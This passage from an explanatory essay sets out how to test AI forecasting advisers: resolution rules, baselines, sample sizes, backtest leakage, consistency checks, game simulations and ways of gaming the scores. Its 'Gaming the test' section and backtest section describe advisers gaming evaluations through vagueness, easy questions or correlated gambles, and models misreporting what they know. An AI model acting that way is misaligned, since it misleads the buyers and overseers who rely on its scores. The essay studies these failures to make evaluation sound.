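The tester then sets the rules for deciding each outcome, before anyone knows it. The ministry defines closure as fourteen consecutive days of very low fuel traffic, but the rule also has to name the source of the figures, since tanker counts and export volumes gave very different pictures of Hormuz. If traffic stops on the last day of the six months, the fourteen days will end after the deadline, so the rule might require all fourteen to fall before the deadline. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* points out that in an unfinished war some answers are "not yet" rather than "no". With a firm deadline, the tester can score "not yet" as "no" and ask the question again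 with a later deadline.

People with no stake in the result should judge whether each forecast came true. Mandel and Barnes used two outside experts, who agreed on 90% of the fifty forecasts they both coded. Software is cheaper but also makes mistakes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1% to 5% when an AI search tool judged the outcomes.

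### Turning claims into scores

If the brief expresses probabilities only in words, the tester needs a table for converting them to numbers before the outcomes are known. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted 2,013 verbal forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration. With the American scale, a tester could score "likely" at 67.5%, the middle of its 55–80% band, and report how much the result changes at either end.

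The tester could also ask the minister what probability the brief conveyed, then score the same claim on the system's number, the official meaning of the probability word it used, and the minister's reading. If the system's number is 62% and the minister understood 80%, the three scores will show where the calibration went wrong. The Canadian study doesn't show what senior readers believed, because its numbers appeared only in internal drafts.

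Every score should be compared with that of a simple baseline. Suppose the neighbour has closed the strait in two of the past forty half-years, which gives a base rate of 5%. If the strait stays open, the system's 30% forecast has a squared error of 0.09, against 0.0025 for the base rate. If it closes, the system's error is 0.49, against 0.9025 for the base rate. The system has the better expected score only if the true chance of closure is above 17.5%. A market price, where one exists, is a harder baseline to beat.

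A weak baseline makes an adviser look good. The Canadian analysts' Brier score of 0.074 was far better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always giving the overall base rate. But Mandel and Barnes did not compare them with a forecaster who always predicted no change, who might also have scored well. Tetlock and Mellers note in *Judging political judgment* (2014) that more than half of the forecasts were almost perfect, which suggests that many questions were easy. Experts in the Canadian study rated the questions' difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could make a surprising outcome look obvious.

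The results also depend on how the tester treats discarded claims. When Mandel and Barnes included the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, scoring those outcomes as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, the Brier score worsened to 0.090. When they instead included the forecasts without numbers and treated each as 50%, it worsened to 0.097. Both are still good scores, so the exclusions did not create the main result.

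The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult and important questions. A correction that pushed their forecasts away from 50% cut the typical calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The drop probably overstates the benefit, because Mandel and Barnes set the correction's strength using the same forecasts they tested it on. They advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction.

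### Adding paired scenarios

The tester then repeats the exercise with pairs of briefs that differ in one detail, such as the navy's deployment or the order of the options, as described earlier. The tester doesn't need to know any outcomes for this part and could finish it in a day.

Before seeing any answers, several experts should write down how far each fact ought to move the forecast. Otherwise, a reviewer could find a reason for almost any response. If the experts agree that mines in a nearby port justify a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points, a rise of 60 points deserves investigation.

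This test also needs enough runs to detect a difference. Suppose the system recommends the small purchase in 80% of runs when that option comes first and 60% when it comes last. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 82 runs of each version.

### How many outcomes does a test need?

Real outcomes are much harder to collect. Suppose that only 70% of the events a system rates 80% likely happen. In twenty such forecasts, a tester might see fourteen events happen, when a calibrated system would average sixteen. But a calibrated system would also get fourteen or fewer about one time in five, so this result is weak evidence of miscalibration.

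To find the number of questions needed, let *p* be the stated probability and *r* the true frequency:

n = [(1.96 × √(p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))) / (p − r)]²

The figure 1.96 limits the risk of wrongly judging a calibrated system to be miscalibrated to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a miscalibrated one. With *p* at 0.8 and *r* at 0.7, the required sample size is about 137.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but strategic questions rarely are. If the neighbour's leader loses power, ten forecasts about the strait could all be wrong. For groups of *m* questions whose outcomes have a correlation of *c*, the tester multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × c. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the test needs 2.8 times as many questions.

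| True frequency of events forecast at 80% | Independent questions needed | Questions needed in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | About 100 |
| 70% | 137 | About 380 |
| 75% | 528 | About 1,480 |

These figures count only forecasts of 80%. If a ministry asks fifty questions every six months and a tenth of the answers are near 80%, it will take almost fourteen years to collect 137 such forecasts. Pooling forecasts from every probability band is faster and can show whether a system is generally too confident. But it can hide opposite errors, such as overconfidence about wars and underconfidence about trade.

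Large studies may contain less evidence than they appear to, because their forecasts can be correlated. The 1,514 Canadian forecasts often came several to a page, from the same analysts and about the same countries. If they fell into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they would carry about as much information as 541 independent forecasts.

A ministry therefore can't determine in one year whether its 80% forecasts are well calibrated, but it can detect large calibration errors and combine its results with tests that don't require waiting for outcomes.

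### Backtests

Backtesting means questioning a model about past events while trying to limit it to what people knew beforehand. It can supply thousands of outcomes at once, but information about those outcomes leaks in through the questions, the search results and the model's memory.

Testing with questions that have already been resolved can give away the answers. Suppose a tester in December 2026 collects resolved questions and includes "Will the strait close before 2030?" It could have been resolved by then only if the strait had closed. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early like this, and that at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Questions written from old news can also reveal their answers. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody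 would have thought to ask in advance.

Date-restricted searches also fail to keep later information out. Paleka and colleagues limited a search for a Japanese peace group to the months before it won the Nobel Prize, and got a page that mentioned the award. Even correctly dated pages can reveal later information, because today's search engine ranks them by what later turned out to matter. A search for "Wuhan" limited to the period before the pandemic prominently featured the city's virology institute.

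Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not work either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions from Metaculus tournaments and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some outcomes fell within the models' training period and others came after it. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about equally on both. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores, and 33% in politics and geopolitics, probably because heavy news coverage makes knowledge of those events harder to suppress.

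To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although they did about equally well on questions new to both. This is only one pair of models, but it is good evidence that memory caused much of the gap. Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem, since about 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing from after the cutoff.

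A model's own account of what it knows is also unreliable. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on American economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 correctly answered 61% of the questions it said it did not know, when guessing would have scored about 27%. Telling it to assume an earlier date cut its claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1% but barely changed its accuracy.

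The safest backtest uses only events from after the model's release and documents saved at the time. That leaves few questions, and each new model makes some of them unusable. The remaining questions may also come from very few crises. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* includes 42 questions about a single conflict, the war with Iran. If their outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, they would provide about as much information as five independent questions.

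### Consistency checks

Some errors in forecasts can be found without waiting for the outcome, because the probabilities are inconsistent. If a system gives a strait a 30% chance of closing within six months and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of staying open for that period, the two add up to 90% instead of 100%, so at least one must be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests forecasters against this rule, P(A) + P(not A) = 1, and others.

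One way to measure such an error is to calculate how much a trader could win from it without risk. At the system's prices, a contract that pays a dollar if the strait closes costs 30 cents, and one that pays a dollar if it stays open costs 60 cents. A trader who buys both pays 90 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. Economists use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) uses these guaranteed profits to measure how consistent a whole set of forecasts is, without needing to know any outcomes.

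The check should include questions that are logically related in more complicated ways. The brief's figures imply an 18.6% chance (0.30 × 0.62) that the strait will close for more than thirty days. If the system answers 25% when asked for that probability directly, at least one of its three figures is wrong. *Dutch Books for Language Models* found that forecasts were less consistent when the logical relationships were more complicated, even for models that did well on simpler ones. Simple checks may no longer distinguish between models, since most of those tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did extremely well on two of them.

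Both *Dutch Books for Language Models* and the earlier work cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) found that more consistent models tend to be more accurate. But a system that gives closure a 2% chance and continued traffic a 98% chance passes the consistency check even if the true risk of closure is 30%. Developers can also make a system's forecasts consistent without improving the judgment behind them. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that removing inconsistencies without losing accuracy is hard, but that having a model compare the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts improved both consistency and accuracy.

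The tester should ask related questions in separate sessions, the way ministers would ask them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* found that the consistency of forecasts varied strongly with how researchers asked for them.

### Worlds that can run again

In a simulated world, the tester can observe what would have happened under a different decision. This is why the Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv for causal questions. As Alexander explains, a researcher can load a saved game, change exactly one thing and play on.

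In the institute's early version of the test, Lee and colleagues tried two changes: switching a civilisation to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models in the pilot predicted the results somewhat better than a forecast that ignored the change. They did not seem to be reacting just to the word "if", because adding a condition that changed nothing barely affected Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score (0.165, against 0.169 without the condition). The researchers describe these trials as demonstrations, and their later work tested causal questions with the epidemic simulator instead.

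Replays also make up for the shortage of outcomes. Lee and colleagues replayed a game 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate a true probability of 70% to within about three percentage points. A single question would then show that a forecast of 80% was too high, whereas detecting the same gap in the real world takes 137 questions.

This measures skill at forecasting Freeciv, a game with fixed rules and computer-controlled players that do not adapt as human opponents would. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, states that good results do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Alexander argues, more modestly, that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal questions might be similar in the game and in reality. That is plausible, but nobody can check it directly, because real causal questions have no observable answers.

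Freeciv is probably more useful for finding faults in a system than for certifying it. *Is Capability a Liability* (2026) describes how models can do well in the game by extending existing trends, then fail when a war or a change of regime breaks those trends. In long-range forecasts of the treasury, about half of the results fell below the models' 10th percentile. In the institute's later test, which covered a wider range of quantities, outcomes were more often above the forecasts. Because the direction of error varied, a ministry could not take one correction from the game and apply it to forecasts of fuel supplies.

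The ministry might prefer to build a simulator of its own strait. The simulator could model tankers and storage tanks fairly well, but the neighbour's behaviour would come from the ministry's assumptions. If those assumptions were wrong, the AI system would score better if its advice reflected the same errors.

### Grading the reasoning

Experts can judge a brief as soon as it arrives, but they may reward the wrong qualities. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the explanations people gave in a large American forecasting tournament with the accuracy of their forecasts. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of these explanations for usefulness, using a checklist of good practice and without seeing the forecast probabilities.

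The ratings correlated at only 0.07 with forecast accuracy. They correlated at 0.62 with the length of the explanation (measured by the square root of its word count), although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. The raters also gave little weight to extreme confidence, one of the clearest signs of a poor forecast. Pairs of raters agreed only slightly more often than chance would produce, with an average kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

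Karvetski and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for sixty patterns, such as the use of statistics or oversimplification, and combined the results into a score. On the same explanations, this score had a correlation of 0.23 with accuracy. For single forecasts, no such measure could have a correlation close to 1, because an event correctly given a 10% chance will still sometimes happen. When results were averaged over many forecasts by the same person, the correlation rose to 0.50 for GPT-4o's score and 0.40 for the human ratings.

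The human raters compared better with the software in a later study that used different questions. They did slightly better than the software on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), but worse at identifying good forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). In the original tournament, past accuracy best predicted which forecasters would do well (a correlation of 0.70, against 0.55 for the software's score). For single forecasts, the software's score was a slightly better predictor than the forecaster's past accuracy (0.16 against 0.13).

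The software was better at picking out poor explanations than at separating good ones from excellent ones, so a ministry could use it to choose which briefs need another look. The ministry should be more cautious about using the software to rank AI advisers, because the scores came from explanations written by people, half of them 35 words or shorter. A language model can add base rates and counterarguments to any conclusion on request, and developers could train it to produce whatever the software scores highly.

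Graders can disagree even when they apply official standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) had fifteen people use the American directive's analytic standards to grade 64 reports on hypothetical problems. Individual grades were unreliable even after training, but averages across several graders were much more consistent. The researchers recommended at least three graders for each report. Graders can still consistently reward the wrong qualities, so the ministry should also check whether highly graded briefs turn out to be more accurate.

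### Scoring the decisions

The minister ultimately cares whether the advice leads to better choices. A tester can measure this by recording the adviser's recommendations, working out their results, and comparing these with the results of a simple policy, such as always making the small purchase.

The Brier score is already a rough measure of this kind. Suppose many ministers each buy fuel if the probability of a closure is above their threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Each minister's avoidable loss is the cost of fuel that proved unnecessary, or the damage from having none minus what the fuel would have cost. If the damage from an unprotected closure counts as 1, the average loss is exactly half the Brier score. But a particular minister has one threshold, and an error changes the decision only if it moves the forecast across that threshold.

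An average Brier score can also hide skill at forecasting rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine fifty questions with even odds and fifty about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives the base rate on the other questions scores 0.125. Another who gives the base rate on the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions scores about 0.10 and ranks higher, since lower scores are better. If the rare events are closures of the strait and the others are routine votes, the minister should prefer the lower-ranked forecaster. Tetlock and Mellers similarly argue that an analyst whose only mistake was missing a world war should not expect praise.

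Scoring decisions works best when the tester can calculate what the rejected options would have achieved. This is fairly easy for fuel, because its value depends mainly on whether the strait closes, but much harder for a naval escort, because nobody sees what would have happened without it.

One good outcome is weak evidence of good advice. On the brief's figures, the large purchase has an expected benefit of −4.2, but it would bring the best result of any option in a long closure, which has a 19% chance of happening. Suppose an adviser put the risk of closure at 90% and recommended the large purchase, and the strait then closed. Closure was three times as likely on the adviser's forecast as on the brief's 30%. A minister who had thought the brief's forecast nine times as credible as the adviser's should still think it three times as credible after the closure.

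The same caution applies to forecasts that look wrong. A question about whether two navies would clash by a certain date may resolve as "no" even though they came within minutes of clashing. Tetlock and Mellers think forecasters who gave higher probabilities in such cases may be right to say it almost happened. But anyone can say this after a failed forecast, so the tester should decide in advance what counts as a near miss, such as warships firing warning shots.

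### Gaming the test

Once scores affect contracts or careers, advisers have reasons to word their advice to score well, and the easiest way is to be vague. If a system's advice is that the neighbour "might" act whenever its confidence is low, only its safest claims can be scored. The tester can require a probability for every important claim, or treat each missing number as 50%.

Easy questions also improve the average score. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.22 on twenty hard questions. If its developer adds eighty questions about events with a 1% chance and the system forecasts 1% for each, its expected average falls to about 0.05. The tester should choose the questions independently and compare the system with a baseline on the same set. The baseline would do just as well on the eighty easy questions, so adding them would not make the system look better by comparison.

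A forecaster who hedges everything can have excellent calibration. Paleka and colleagues describe an election for pope with 100 candidates. Someone who gives each candidate a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred wins. Another forecaster gives five favourites 10% each, including the eventual winner, and everyone else 0.5%. These forecasts are more useful but look less well calibrated, because 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%. They also have a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099, where lower is better), which is a good reason to publish Brier scores alongside calibration.

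A bolder system might gamble on an event that decides many answers at once. Suppose twenty questions all depend on whether the neighbour's leader wins an election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25. A gambler who treats one result as certain scores either 0 or 1, so its expected score is worse, at 0.5, but it has an even chance of ranking first. If ten systems each picked a side at random, at least one would almost certainly get a perfect score. Testing over several separate periods makes this gamble much less likely to succeed, because the gambler has to guess correctly each time.

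### What an evaluator should publish

A buyer needs at least the following results to judge a claim that an adviser is calibrated:

- **Claims:** how many claims the briefs contained, how many the evaluator scored, and why it left out the rest.
- **Rules:** who chose the questions, when they fixed the rules for deciding outcomes, and how they converted words into probabilities.
- **System:** the exact model, instructions and tools, and whether it could see market prices or other people's forecasts.
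- **Accuracy:** the Brier score and its parts, next to a simple baseline on the same questions.
- **Calibration:** the number of forecasts in each probability band and how many of those events happened, with separate figures for conflict questions and for different time horizons.
- **Uncertainty:** margins of error that allow for related questions, and the number of separate crises behind them.
- **Context:** how forecasts and recommendations changed in each pair of scenarios, with the number of runs and the changes that experts expected beforehand.
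- **Other tests:** results from backtests, consistency checks, simulations and graders, reported separately from real forecasts, with the model's release date beside any backtest.
- **Decisions:** the gain or loss from following the advice at the buyer's own threshold, including the worst misses.
- **Failures:** every system, version and test period that the evaluator tried, including those with poor results.
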